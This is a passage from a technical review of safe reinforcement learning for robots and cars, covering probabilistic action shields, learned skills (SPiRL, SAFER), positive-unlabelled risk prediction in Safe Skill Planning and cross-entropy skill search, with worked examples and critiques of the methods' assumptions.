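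The probabilities of safety come from a short program of logical rules, combined with neural networks that interpret the sensors. For example, suppose a car's camera indicates an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 90% chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards one. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If braking is always safe and steering left is safe with probability 0.8, the shield has this effect:

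| Action | Original probability | Chance of being safe | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Brake | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Steer left | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The products add up to 0.60, the original chance of a safe action. Dividing each product by 0.60 gives the new probabilities, which raise the chance of a safe action to about 78%.

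This shield handles uncertain sensor readings well, and the learning algorithm can account for the shield's effect when updating the policy. Yang and colleagues prove that learning converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in every state.

But reweighting does not enforce a particular limit. The car still has a 22% chance of an unsafe action. In the two-route example, a robot that picks each route half the time would still take the short one on about 48% of crossings, because the weights, 90% and 99%, are nearly equal. A policy that always accelerates would not change. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for unsafe policies during training, and the designer has to choose the penalty's weight.

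### The costs of relying on a shield

Most shields depend on the accuracy of their models. Könighofer and colleagues point out that if a model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. A shield also cannot ensure that a camera recognises an obstacle. Some shields learn their models during training, as in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), but the agent then needs experience before the shield is reliable. Others adapt when a robot's dynamics change after training.

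Large models take a lot of computation to analyse. Current methods can handle billions of states, according to Könighofer and colleagues, but real applications may need far more. Leaving out details that do not affect safety can make a model much smaller. Jansen and colleagues reduced one Pac-Man model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² by ignoring which dots the player had eaten. They also calculated the risk from each ghost separately. The shield for their largest maze still took about six hours to compute on a single processor core.

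A designer can also shield only the most dangerous places. In Jansen and colleagues' simulated warehouse, forklifts often collided near the exit. With no shield, the agent completed 16% of its training episodes. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more than eight had little further effect. Other shields save work by checking whole skills instead of single actions.

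Partial observation makes a shield more restrictive. If the robot on the icy grid cannot tell B1 from B2, the shield has to block "up" in both cells, even though "up" is safe in B1. Finding the best policy under partial observation can be impossible for any algorithm. A cautious shield is easier to compute because it can block some safe actions as long as it allows no unsafe ones.

When a robot's position and speed are continuous, there may be no action that meets all of a shield's requirements. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that checks, before deployment, whether every possible combination of sensor readings and shield memory leaves at least one safe action. If it finds an exception, the designer has to change the requirements. During use, the shield replaces an unsafe action with the closest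 safe one. For example, if an action would move a robot 1 m towards a wall that is 0.4 m away, the shield could shorten the move to 0.4 m.

The proof requires a correct, deterministic model of how the robot's actions affect everything the safety rules cover. Rules that depend on the past must cover a limited number of steps. Kim and colleagues tested the method on a robot that used distance sensors to navigate around unfamiliar obstacles. Without a shield, the trained robot reached its target in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. The researchers report that the shield kept the robot safe without reducing its success rate.

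A shield can also block too much. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages near buildings, in wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly around a building. Risk thresholds of 3% and 5% let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and collected more reward than with the strict shield or with none. But it also crashed more than with the strict shield. They also warn that blocking dangerous states can slow learning, because visiting those states may help the agent understand its task.

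An agent can come to depend on its shield. If the robot in B2 proposes "up" and receives the reward for the move that replaces it, it may learn to propose "up" every time. This is harmless while the shield is on, but without it the robot would walk onto the ice. Punishing blocked proposals makes the habit less likely, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that it does not guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, whether or not blocked proposals are punished.

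## Skills learned from recorded behaviour, and how unsafe recordings are used

Most of the shields and predictors described so far check one action at a time. A robot that chooses skills commits to a sequence of actions, so a check has to cover the whole sequence. If the robot learns its skills from recordings, its safety also depends on what those recordings contain.

### Options: choosing several steps at once

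Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the standard definition of a skill, which they call an option. An option o has three parts:

- a start set, containing the states in which the agent may choose the option
- an inner policy πₒ(a|s), which picks the actions while the option runs
- a stopping rule βₒ(s), the probability that the option ends when it reaches state s

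In the two-route example, "take the long route" could be an option. Its start set is the doorway, its inner policy steers the robot across the room, and its stopping rule equals 1 at the far door or after a fall, and 0 everywhere else. A single action is also an option, one that always stops after one step.

A start set can prevent a skill from starting in states where it would be dangerous, such as the top of a staircase for a fast stride. But researchers often let skills start in any state, according to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field.

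Choosing among options turns a Markov decision process into a semi-Markov decision process, in which a decision can last any number of steps. If option o runs for k steps and stops in state s′, its value is:

Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′) ]

Here V(s′) is the expected return from s′ onwards. Ten-step skills cut 1,000 decisions to 100. They also make planning faster, because each calculation spans more steps. Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms with the goal in a doorway. After two rounds of calculation with single moves, only the cells within two moves of the goal had accurate values, whereas with options for walking to a doorway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds.

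Making fewer decisions does not by itself reduce the danger. If each step has a 0.1% risk, as in the earlier example, a ten-step skill has a risk of about 1%, so 100 skills are as dangerous as 1,000 single steps.

### How SPiRL learns skills

Engineers can write a few options by hand, but this is impractical for a robot arm that needs hundreds of movements. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, learn options from recordings. Their method, SPiRL, treats any recorded sequence of H actions as a skill. The recordings need no rewards or task labels.

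Most possible sequences are useless. Even with only four actions to choose from, there are over a million sequences of ten. SPiRL therefore trains three neural networks:

- The encoder reads a recorded action sequence and outputs a probability distribution q(z|a) over a vector z of ten numbers.
- The decoder turns a vector z back into H actions.
- The skill prior p(z|s) receives only the current state and predicts which vectors the recorded behaviour would use there.

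For each sequence, training reduces this loss:

loss = Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² + b · KL( q(z|a) ‖ N(0, I) ) + KL( q(z|a) ‖ p(z|s) )

The first term compares the recorded actions aᵢ with the decoded actions âᵢ. The second term, which has a small weight b, keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution so the policy can later draw new vectors from the same region. The third term trains the prior to match the encoder. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Constrained Policy Optimization also uses.

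The third term makes the prior cover every skill recorded in similar states, which could be a problem for safety. If half the recordings pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, a prior with a single peak has to cover both. It may then give a high probability to vectors in between, which could decode into walking straight at the pillar. Pertsch and colleagues also tried priors with several peaks and found that a single peak worked equally well, but they measured success at the task.

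In a new task, a policy π(z|s) picks a vector, the robot carries out the H decoded actions, and the policy picks again. Its objective is:

maximise E[ Σ ( R(s, z) − α · KL( π(z|s) ‖ p(z|s) ) ) ]

R(s, z) is the total reward during the skill. The penalty keeps the policy near the skill prior. Its weight α adjusts like a Lagrange multiplier, rising when the divergence is above a target, which was 5 for the robot-arm tasks. If the policy and prior have equal spread, a divergence of 5 means their averages differ by about 3.2 standard deviations.

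This limit restricts how far the agent's behaviour can differ from the recorded behaviour. The objective has no cost term for constraint violations, so the agent's caution depends only on the recordings and the task reward.

SPiRL applies its discount factor, γ = 0.99, once per skill. With ten-step skills, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 90% of its value, compared with about 37% for an agent that chooses single actions and discounts at every step.

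In one test, the researchers recorded 85,000 runs through small random mazes and then set the agent a goal in a maze four times as large. Only the SPiRL method reached the goal. An agent that picked skills at random, without the prior, often ran into walls.

The researchers also trained SPiRL on poorer recordings, in which the agent hit a wall 2.5 times per run on average. The new agent still learned to reach a distant goal reliably in under a million steps. This is good evidence that SPiRL tolerates poorer recordings, but the test did not measure how often the new agent hit walls. The prior has no information that collisions are bad, so it learns to imitate them along with everything else.

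### Why removing the unsafe recordings can backfire

Slack and colleagues argue that training only on safe recordings can encourage unsafe behaviour. Training a generative model, such as a skill prior, raises the likelihood of the recorded actions. Total probability is fixed, so the likelihood of some other actions must fall, but safe recordings alone do not determine which ones. If every recording shows a gripper lifting an object straight out of a box, the network may barely distinguish that path from one a centimetre to the side, where the gripper would hit the box.

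The paper that introduced SAFER tested this on PARROT, the method from *Parrot* (2020), which learns an invertible network that turns a vector z into a single action. Trained only on safe and successful grasping, PARROT often gave a high likelihood to unsafe actions in recordings it had not seen, while SAFER gave them a much lower likelihood. On new tasks, PARROT caused bursts of violations early in training, when the policy relied most on the actions the prior made likely.

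PARROT had even more violations and succeeded less often when the unsafe recordings were included as ordinary examples. SAFER uses these recordings as examples of what to avoid.

### How SAFER uses unsafe examples

SAFER needs recordings in which every action has a label, safe or unsafe. One network reads the 16 most recent camera images and infers a safety variable c, a vector of eight numbers. If the robot's arm hides the edge of a box, for example, the earlier images may still show where it is. A second, invertible network turns the vector z, the current state s and the safety variable c into an action. Both networks train on the same objective:

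maximise E[ log p(a_safe|s, c) − w · log p(a_unsafe|s, c) ] − KL( q(c|recent states) ‖ p(c) )

The first term makes safe actions more likely and the second makes unsafe ones less likely. The third keeps the distribution of c close to a fixed one, which stabilised training. The second term can grow without bound, since making an unsafe action 100 times less likely adds 4.6 times the term's weight, w, however unlikely the action already was. Slack and colleagues therefore kept w at or below 0.0001 and froze the term if it started to diverge.

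They derive this objective from a chance constraint on the likelihood of unsafe actions, and describe it as a lower bound on the constrained objective. But they finally replace that likelihood with its logarithm, for numerical stability. A number's logarithm is always smaller than the number, so subtracting the logarithm instead gives a higher value. The result is therefore no longer a lower bound, and a high score does not show that the constraint holds.

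In a new task, both networks stay fixed and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to choose z. The policy learns from the task reward and receives no cost signal, so its only information about danger comes from the recordings. The designer also restricts each number in z to a range from −η to η, because values near zero tend to produce the actions that the prior makes likely. An algorithm narrows this range until at most a chosen share of the recorded actions inside it are unsafe.

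Slack and colleagues call these actions skills, but the policy picks a new one at every step. SAFER therefore transfers knowledge about safety between tasks but does not reduce the number of decisions the policy makes.

### The grasping experiments

Slack and colleagues built 40 simulated tasks based on the children's game Operation, in which a robot arm has to lift an object out of a box without touching the box. A scripted controller with added noise produced the recordings. They tested SAFER on six of the harder tasks, with a range of z that allowed at most 15% unsafe actions. Each cell below shows the success rate and the number of violations over 50,000 training steps:

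| Task | No recordings | PARROT | PARROT with c | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%; 2,045 | 0%; 6,332 | 5%; 5,929 | 21%; 610 |
| 2 | 0%; 876 | 13%; 307 | 24%; 1,576 | 87%; 51 |
| 3 | 0%; 1,055 | 26%; 13 | 27%; 1,039 | 89%; 10 |
| 4 | 0%; 2,736 | 16%; 541 | 1%; 5,056 | 28%; 455 |
| 5 | 0%; 2,188 | 34%; 2,414 | 7%; 2,796 | 54%; 1,707 |
| 6 | 2%; 756 | 6%; 932 | 12%; 2,085 | 83%; 7 |

SAFER had the highest success rate and the fewest violations on every task. On tasks 3 and 4, however, the difference in violations between SAFER and PARROT was much smaller than the variation between runs. On task 1, PARROT caused three times as many violations as an agent that used no recordings, which supports the warning about training only on safe data.

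PARROT with the safety variable c but without the unsafe examples (fourth column) had more violations than plain PARROT on five of the six tasks. SAFER without c succeeded at most 10% of the time on tasks 2 and 5. SAFER therefore needed both c and the unsafe examples.

The low violation counts also depended on the trained policy. Another baseline took 90% of its actions at random from SAFER's prior and the rest from an ordinary learning agent. It had between 2,240 and 6,203 violations per task and almost never succeeded.

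On task 5, a very narrow range of z reduced violations but also stopped the robot from solving the task. A limit of about 15% unsafe actions gave the best balance between safety and task success. Finding that limit required counting violations on the new task, which a designer could not do without a cost signal.

### What the safety guarantee assumes

Slack and colleagues also claim that some range of z contains only safe actions, so that any policy restricted to it would be safe. Their proof makes two assumptions:

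- Every state offers at least one safe action.
- In every state, every safe action has a much higher likelihood under the prior than every unsafe one.

The second assumes most of what a designer would want to prove. It is also unlikely to hold exactly for a network trained on a finite set of images.

Even with both assumptions, the proof has a gap, because it treats the actions with z closest to zero as the most likely. An action's likelihood also depends on how much the network stretches or compresses the space around it. Suppose z is a single number, and the network preserves distances near z = 0 but shrinks them tenfold near z = 2. The action at z = 2 then has a likelihood of 0.54, compared with 0.40 at z = 0. An unsafe action could therefore lie in the middle of the permitted range, even if every safe action were more likely than it.

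The guarantee also covers only violations caused by the next action, so an action that makes a crash unavoidable five steps later counts as safe. When actions were drawn at random from the prior, the share of unsafe ones was close to the chosen limit. A trained policy does not draw at random, however, and may favour actions for which the prior is wrong.

SAFER also needs many labelled examples, including unsafe ones. To make labelling easier, the later paper *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses people's comparisons of pairs of recorded behaviours and their labels of whether each behaviour is safe, instead of a reward and a cost for every step.

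### Acting without looking

SPiRL's decoder receives only the vector z, so the whole action sequence is fixed when the skill starts (open-loop execution). Sutton and colleagues' options are more flexible, because the inner policy can respond to a new state at every step.

The car in the earlier example travels at 20 m/s, makes ten decisions per second and needs 40 m to stop. Suppose it starts a ten-step skill that keeps its speed constant when it is 50 m from an obstacle. After five steps it is 40 m away and could still just stop. After ten steps it is 30 m away, and the crash is unavoidable. A check at each step could have started the braking in time, but a check on the whole skill has to predict the crash before the first action. A check at the start also cannot respond to a pedestrian who steps into the road during the skill.

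Zhang and Guo reuse SPiRL's encoder, decoder and prior in Safe Skill Planning, and add a predictor that estimates a skill's risk before the agent starts it.

An agent can reduce its commitment to a skill by interrupting it. Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent never lowers its expected return by dropping a skill whenever switching to another has a higher value. In a navigation example, interruption cut the journey from 600 steps to 474, compared with 425 for the best route using single actions. The proof requires accurate values for continuing and for switching. It also concerns return, so interruption favours safety only if violations reduce the return enough.

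Another way is to give the decoder the current state at every step, as Pertsch, Lee and colleagues (2021) do in *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills*. The policy still chooses a new vector only every ten steps. This made little difference in a simple maze, but a simulated arm with seven joints completed kitchen tasks more reliably. In the original SPiRL experiments, giving the decoder the state could make learning worse, but that decoder received the state only at the start of each skill, so it could not correct errors along the way.

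Robots that imitate recordings often do best with medium-length action sequences, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026). They perform poorly with very short sequences and react slowly with very long ones. The best length can also change during a task. The method in *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) lets a robot arm run longer sequences when reaching towards a cube and shorter ones when grasping it.

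If the agent does commit to a whole option, a shield can assess the option in advance. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend Yang and colleagues' probabilistic logic shield in this way. They define the safety of an option as:

P(safe|s, o) = E[ P(safe|s₀, a₀) · P(safe|s₁, a₁) · … ]

An option's probability of being safe is the product of the probabilities that each step is safe until the option stops, so an option with ten steps that are each 99% safe is about 90% safe. A network learns this value from experience, and the shield raises the probability of choosing safer options.

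The shield was tested on a simulated city grid, where each option drove the agent to the next intersection. With a network trained in advance, the agent had almost no violations on the larger map. When the network was trained alongside the policy, the agent had 87% fewer violations than with unshielded options and 83% fewer than with a Lagrangian method. The tests used correct safety rules and perfect sensors.

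Unlike Srinivasan and colleagues' risk predictor, this estimate does not depend on what the policy does after the option ends. That makes it easier to reuse, but it leaves out any danger that remains when the option ends. For example, an option could count as perfectly safe even if it ends with the car 30 m from an obstacle and still travelling at 20 m/s.

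## Estimating how risky a skill is when few violations are recorded

Zhang and Guo's Safe Skill Planning (SSkP) first learns SPiRL's skills and a risk predictor from recordings. The robot then learns its task, using the predictor to choose safer skills. The predictor takes a state s and a skill vector z and outputs p(s, z), the estimated probability that starting skill z in state s leads to a violation.

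A classifier normally learns from confirmed examples of both classes, here dangerous and safe state-skill pairs. Recordings of a robot that operates cautiously contain few falls, and the steps without a fall are not confirmed safe. Zhang and Guo therefore use positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, which trains a classifier using only confirmed positives and unlabeled examples.

### Which pairs count as positive

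A pair is labelled positive, meaning dangerous, if the recording shows a violation within the next H = 10 steps, the length of one skill. Every other pair is unlabelled. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023) describe the same structure in medical records in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*. A patient with a diagnosis has the disease, but an untested patient may have it too.

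Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning estimates what fraction of the unlabelled pairs is dangerous and uses that estimate to correct the training loss. Treating every unlabelled pair as safe would instead train the predictor to rate near misses as harmless.

### A loss without confirmed safe examples

Let L⁺ be the average penalty for failing to call a set of pairs dangerous, and L⁻ the average penalty for failing to call them safe:

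L⁺(set) = −E[ log p(s, z) ]

L⁻(set) = −E[ log(1 − p(s, z)) ]

The class prior κ is the share of all pairs that are dangerous. With complete labels, the predictor would minimise:

κ · L⁺(positives) + (1 − κ) · L⁻(negatives)

The second term needs confirmed negatives, which the recordings don't provide. But if the unlabelled set is a fair sample of all pairs, it is a mixture of positives and negatives in known proportions:

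L⁻(unlabelled) = κ · L⁻(positives) + (1 − κ) · L⁻(negatives)

Rearranging gives the missing term from quantities that the recordings do provide:

(1 − κ) · L⁻(negatives) = L⁻(unlabelled) − κ · L⁻(positives)

Suppose κ = 0.1, and the predictor outputs a risk of 0.8 for every truly dangerous pair and 0.1 for every truly safe one. The penalty for calling a pair safe is then −log 0.2 ≈ 1.609 for a dangerous pair and −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105 for a safe one. The unlabelled loss is 0.1 × 1.609 + 0.9 × 0.105, or about 0.256. We can estimate from the labelled positives that dangerous pairs contribute 0.1 × 1.609 ≈ 0.161 of this. Subtracting that leaves 0.095, which is the contribution of the safe pairs, so we can calculate it without labelling any pair as safe.

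Without the correction, nearly two-thirds of the unlabelled loss would come from dangerous pairs that the predictor had rated correctly, and training would lower their predicted risk.

### Keeping the loss from going negative

The estimated loss on negatives can fall below zero, although the true loss can't. Suppose a large network memorises the labelled positives and assigns them a risk of 0.9999, and assigns every unlabelled pair a risk of 0.01. The unlabelled loss is then 0.010 and the correction is 0.1 × 9.21 = 0.921, so the estimate is −0.911. This score looks excellent, but the network misses every dangerous pair that has no label.

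Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, proposed a lower limit on the estimate, which SSkP adopts:

PU loss = κ · L⁺(positives) + max(−ξ, L⁻(unlabelled) − κ · L⁻(positives))

The slack ξ allows slightly negative values, since small batches of data give noisy estimates. Zhang and Guo set it to 0.

Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits, with even digits as positives. They used 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. Without the limit, the training loss fell below zero while the loss on new images rose. With the limit, the network reached a lower test loss than an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives.

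The limit only partly removes the benefit of memorising. In the example, the useful predictor has a total loss of about 0.117, while the memorising network's loss is almost exactly 0 even after the correction. Kiryo and colleagues' training algorithm therefore also takes a reverse step, which raises the estimate, when the estimate for a batch is too low. Zhang and Guo describe minimising the limited loss but do not mention this step.

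### Are the labelled positives typical?

The subtraction works only if the labelled positives resemble the unlabelled ones. Most PU methods assume that every positive is equally likely to be labelled. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) calls this assumption strong and usually unrealistic. It also considers a biased alternative, in which positives that look like negatives are less likely to be labelled.

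SSkP's labels have this bias because they depend on how soon the violation comes. For example, the car 30 m from the obstacle crashes 20 steps later even with full braking. The last ten steps before the crash give positive pairs, but the ten before those go into the unlabelled set, even though the crash was already unavoidable.

PU learning does little to recover these earlier pairs. They affect the loss only through L⁻(unlabelled), which is lowest when their predicted risk is zero. The correction offsets this only for pairs that resemble the labelled ones. The predictor may still give some early warning if a state 15 steps before a crash looks much like one eight steps before it, but otherwise it learns to rate the earlier state as safe.

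Srinivasan and colleagues' predictor has no such cut-off, because it passes risk back from each state to the one before. SSkP's simpler rule avoids basing predictions on other predictions, but it cannot account for danger more than ten steps ahead. Ideally, the horizon should cover the longest delay between an irrecoverable state and the violation. Thomas and colleagues found that ten simulated steps worked slightly better than five in SMBPO. Ten steps may be enough for a toppling robot, but Zhang and Guo do not test other horizons.

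### Removing the known positives

The derivation also assumes that the unlabelled set is a sample of all pairs, with dangerous ones in their usual proportion. A survey, *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), calls this the case-control scenario, where the positives and the unlabelled examples are sampled separately. SSkP instead removes the known positives from a single set of recordings, so the remaining pairs contain too few dangerous ones.

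If a share f of the positives has labels, the share of positives left in the unlabelled set is:

(1 − f)κ / (1 − fκ)

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give this formula and show that ignoring the change biases the loss. In the running example, the correction still subtracts 0.161, although much of what it is meant to cancel has gone:

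| Share of positives removed | Positives left in unlabelled set | Unlabelled loss | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.256 | 0.095 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.185 | 0.024 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.122 | −0.039, raised to 0 |

The correct value is 0.095 in every row. In the last row, the lower limit takes effect even though the network has memorised nothing.

Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk compared the mismatched loss with the correct one on 18 datasets of images, text and tables. When 10% of positives had labels, the mismatched loss did about as well, and sometimes better. When 90% had labels, its accuracy on handwritten digits was 68%, compared with 99% for the correct loss. The estimate quickly fell to zero during training, and the algorithm then made updates that undid useful learning.

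The difference was under one percentage point on the three datasets with the lowest share of positives, 11% to 15% of examples. This is weak reassurance for predicting rare falls. In one of these datasets, a collection of hate speech, both methods were about 89% to 90% accurate, but a classifier that never flagged anything would also score about 89%.

The remedy is to put the labelled positives back into the unlabelled set when computing L⁻(unlabelled), which Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk describe as a one-line code change. Kiryo and colleagues' main experiments already used all the training data as the unlabelled set. In one of Wang and colleagues' image tests, the change raised the accuracy of Kiryo and colleagues' method from 82.0% to 85.5%.

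How much the mismatch affects SSkP depends on what counts as a positive. If a positive is a pair that was followed by a fall within ten steps, nearly all positives are labelled and f is close to 1. The correction then subtracts a loss for positives that are no longer in the unlabelled set, so an ordinary classifier would be better. If a positive is any pair that could have led to a fall, more positives remain in the unlabelled set, but they are the less obvious ones, so the labelled positives are not typical. Returning the known positives to the unlabelled set fixes the subtraction but does not make the labelled positives more typical.

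### Choosing the class prior

The designer also has to supply κ. Zhang and Guo cite methods for estimating it from the data but do not report the value they used. Kiryo and colleagues tested values from 20% too low to 20% too high. Underestimates generally did more harm than overestimates, and on one image dataset the highest value worked best, perhaps because it counteracted memorising.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, used the same loss to train robots from demonstrations. They treated successful demonstrations as positives and the robot's own attempts as unlabelled. In an object-lifting task with a robot arm, the classifier classified everything as a failure when κ was low and as a success when κ was high. For a risk predictor, the corresponding errors would be missed dangers and false alarms.

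Xu and Denil chose κ by trial and error and kept it fixed, although they note that the true share of successes should rise as the robot improves. In SSkP, the true share of dangerous pairs should fall as the robot learns to stay upright, so a value that suits the start of training may later be too high.

### Labels for skills the robot did not use

SPiRL's encoder needs ten actions to produce a skill vector. A violation ends the recording, so of the ten positive states before a fall, only the earliest has ten actions after it. Zhang and Guo avoid this problem by pairing each recorded state with a skill drawn from the skill prior, instead of encoding the recorded actions. However, the label still depends on what happened after the recorded actions.

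This removes the information that the predictor most needs. Suppose the recordings contain 100 visits to similar states in which the robot leans forward. In 40 it takes a long stride and falls, and in 60 it takes a short step and stays up. The prior learns these proportions, so it draws a long stride 40% of the time, whatever the robot did on that visit. On average, the data look like this:

| Source of the skill | Skill in the pair | Fall followed | No fall followed | Share positive |
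|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | Long stride | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Recorded actions | Short step | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| Skill prior | Long stride | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Skill prior | Short step | 24 | 36 | 40% |

When skills are sampled from the prior, a short step and a long stride appear equally dangerous. The predictor can learn from the recordings that leaning forward is risky, but it has no direct evidence that the short step is safer. If the recorded robot always behaved the same way in a given state, the sampled skill would be close to the one it used and the label would be roughly correct, but the recordings would contain no alternative to compare it with.

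Online training supplies some of the missing evidence. Each time the robot carries out a skill, SSkP stores the starting state with the skill the robot used. It also stores each later state the robot passes through during the skill, but pairs it with a skill drawn from the prior. A full ten-step skill therefore yields ten pairs, one of which contains the skill that produced the outcome.

The online labels also differ slightly from the ten-step rule. If the robot falls three steps into a skill, Zhang and Guo's algorithm marks those three pairs as positive. The seven pairs before them are within ten steps of the fall, but they are already in the unlabelled set because they belong to the previous skill, which ended without a fall. PU learning suits this case better than ordinary classification because it does not treat those seven pairs as confirmed safe.

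### Where the recordings came from

Zhang and Guo trained an SMBPO agent for 10 million steps and collected 100,000 transitions (recorded steps) from it as demonstrations. SSkP then trained online for 1 million steps, a tenth as many as the SMBPO agent.

The violation totals for SSkP cover only those 1 million steps and leave out any violations the SMBPO agent caused while learning. This is fair if suitable recordings already exist, for example from human operators. If the owner first has to train another agent on the same physical robot, that agent's falls should count toward the total.

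A well-trained agent also produces few positive examples. Zhang and Guo do not report how many violations the recordings contain. If episodes lasted 1,000 steps and one in ten ended in a fall, the 100,000 transitions would include about ten falls and 100 positive pairs, or 0.1% of the data. Thananjeyan and colleagues avoided such a shortage by causing violations on purpose.

Zavitsanos and Paliouras warn that with so few positives, the unlabelled examples dominate the loss. With κ = 0.001, a predictor that gives every pair a risk of 0.001 cannot separate dangerous pairs from safe ones, yet its PU loss is only about 0.008. The earlier predictor, with risks of 0.8 and 0.1, separates them perfectly but has a loss of about 0.106. Zavitsanos and Paliouras propose a loss that gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right, so that the few difficult positives count for more.

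### How much the amount of data matters

Zhang and Guo repeated their training with smaller shares of the recordings on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper. They scored each run by reward per violation, where higher is better. The table gives averages over five runs, with the spread between runs:

| Share of recordings | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 8.86 ± 1.93 |
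| 50% | 19.30 ± 9.33 | 7.96 ± 1.23 |
| 20% | 15.09 ± 10.56 | 6.17 ± 1.15 |
| 10% | 10.06 ± 6.79 | 4.94 ± 0.88 |

With a tenth of the data, the score fell by 57% in Ant and 44% in Hopper. The Hopper result is more convincing because the drop is about twice the largest spread. In Ant, the spread with all the data is larger than the drop, so five runs are too few to measure the effect well.

The recordings also train the encoder, decoder and skill prior, so a lower score could come from clumsier skills, poorer risk estimates or both. Separating these causes would require training the skills on all the recordings and the predictor on only some of them. The test also doesn't show whether more ordinary walking would help as much as a few more recorded falls. Under the assumptions above, 10% of the recordings would contain about one fall, and the predictor would start online training with only ten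 positive pairs.

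## Searching for a safer skill before acting

A warning helps only if the robot has a safer alternative. Srinivasan and colleagues' robot picks another of the actions its policy proposes, while Recovery RL switches to a second policy. Safe Skill Planning (SSkP) starts from the skills its policy is most likely to choose and searches for one with a lower predicted risk, using a general search procedure called the cross-entropy method.

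### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method began as a way to estimate the probability of rare events, such as a telephone network blocking a call. Ordinary simulation spends nearly all its runs on cases where the event doesn't occur. Reuven Rubinstein's 1997 algorithm adjusted the simulation in stages until the rare event became common, then corrected the estimate for the adjustment. In an example from *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005), the event had a probability of about 1 in 75,000. Ordinary simulation needed 100 million runs to estimate this to within about 3%, and the cross-entropy method needed about 105,000.

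The same idea can find good solutions, because a very good solution is also a rare event among random guesses. De Boer and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. A program guesses the string and finds out only how many digits are right. It starts with a 50% chance of a 1 in each position. In each round, it makes 50 guesses, keeps the best tenth, and changes each position's chance of a 1 to the share of ones among the guesses it kept. In their run, the probabilities matched the hidden string after three rounds.

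When the unknowns are continuous, the program draws candidates from a normal distribution, keeps the best ones (the elites) and refits the distribution's mean and spread to make the elites as likely as possible. This is equivalent to minimising a Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called cross-entropy.

### From 512 candidates to one skill

Each time the robot needs a new skill, the planner described by Zhang and Guo takes these steps:

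1. It takes the policy's distribution over skill vectors in the current state, which has a mean and a spread for each of the ten numbers in a vector.
2. It draws 512 skill vectors from this distribution.
3. The risk predictor estimates the probability that each one leads to a violation.
4. The planner keeps the 64 vectors with the lowest predicted risk.
5. It computes a new mean and variance for each of the ten numbers:

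μ = (1/64) Σ z

σ² = (1/64) Σ (z − μ)²

6. It draws 512 new vectors from the new distribution and repeats steps 3 to 5, for six rounds in all.
7. It draws one vector from the final distribution. The decoder turns this vector into ten actions, and the robot carries them out.

In the 2025 preprint by Zhang and Guo, the search starts from the skill prior in the pseudocode but from the policy in the text. In the journal version, it starts from the policy in both.

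Each search takes 3,072 risk predictions. This is practical because the robot searches only once every ten steps and the predictor doesn't have to simulate what happens next. Planners more often use the cross-entropy method to search over sequences of single actions, as in the standard version given in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020). That version executes only the first action of the final mean sequence and then searches again, so it can revise the rest of the plan at every step. SSkP carries out all ten actions before it searches again, unless a violation ends the episode.

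### Learning while the planner is on

The policy and the predictor both keep learning during online training:

1. After each skill, SSkP records the starting state, the skill the planner chose, the total reward during the skill and the state in which it ended.
2. It also labels the new pairs of states and skills and adds them to the predictor's training data.
3. At the end of each episode, it updates the predictor with the positive-unlabelled loss.
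4. It then updates the policy with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

Soft actor-critic trains networks called critics to estimate the return from each skill, and shifts the policy towards skills with high estimates. SSkP replaces soft actor-critic's usual bonus for randomness with SPiRL's penalty for diverging from the skill prior. It updates these networks 200 times for every 1,000 steps in the environment.

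The policy's objective has no cost term. A fall ends the episode and all later reward is lost, which somewhat discourages falling, but the predicted risk affects the policy only through the planner's choice of skills. The critics assign the reward to the skill the robot carried out, as Könighofer and colleagues also recommend for shields.

### A skill with a single number

A simple case shows how far the search moves. Suppose a skill is one number z, the policy draws it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and predicted risk rises steadily with z. The safest candidates are then always the lowest ones. Keeping the lowest eighth moves the mean down by 1.65 standard deviations and shrinks the spread to 0.43. Each later round has the same effect relative to the spread that is left:

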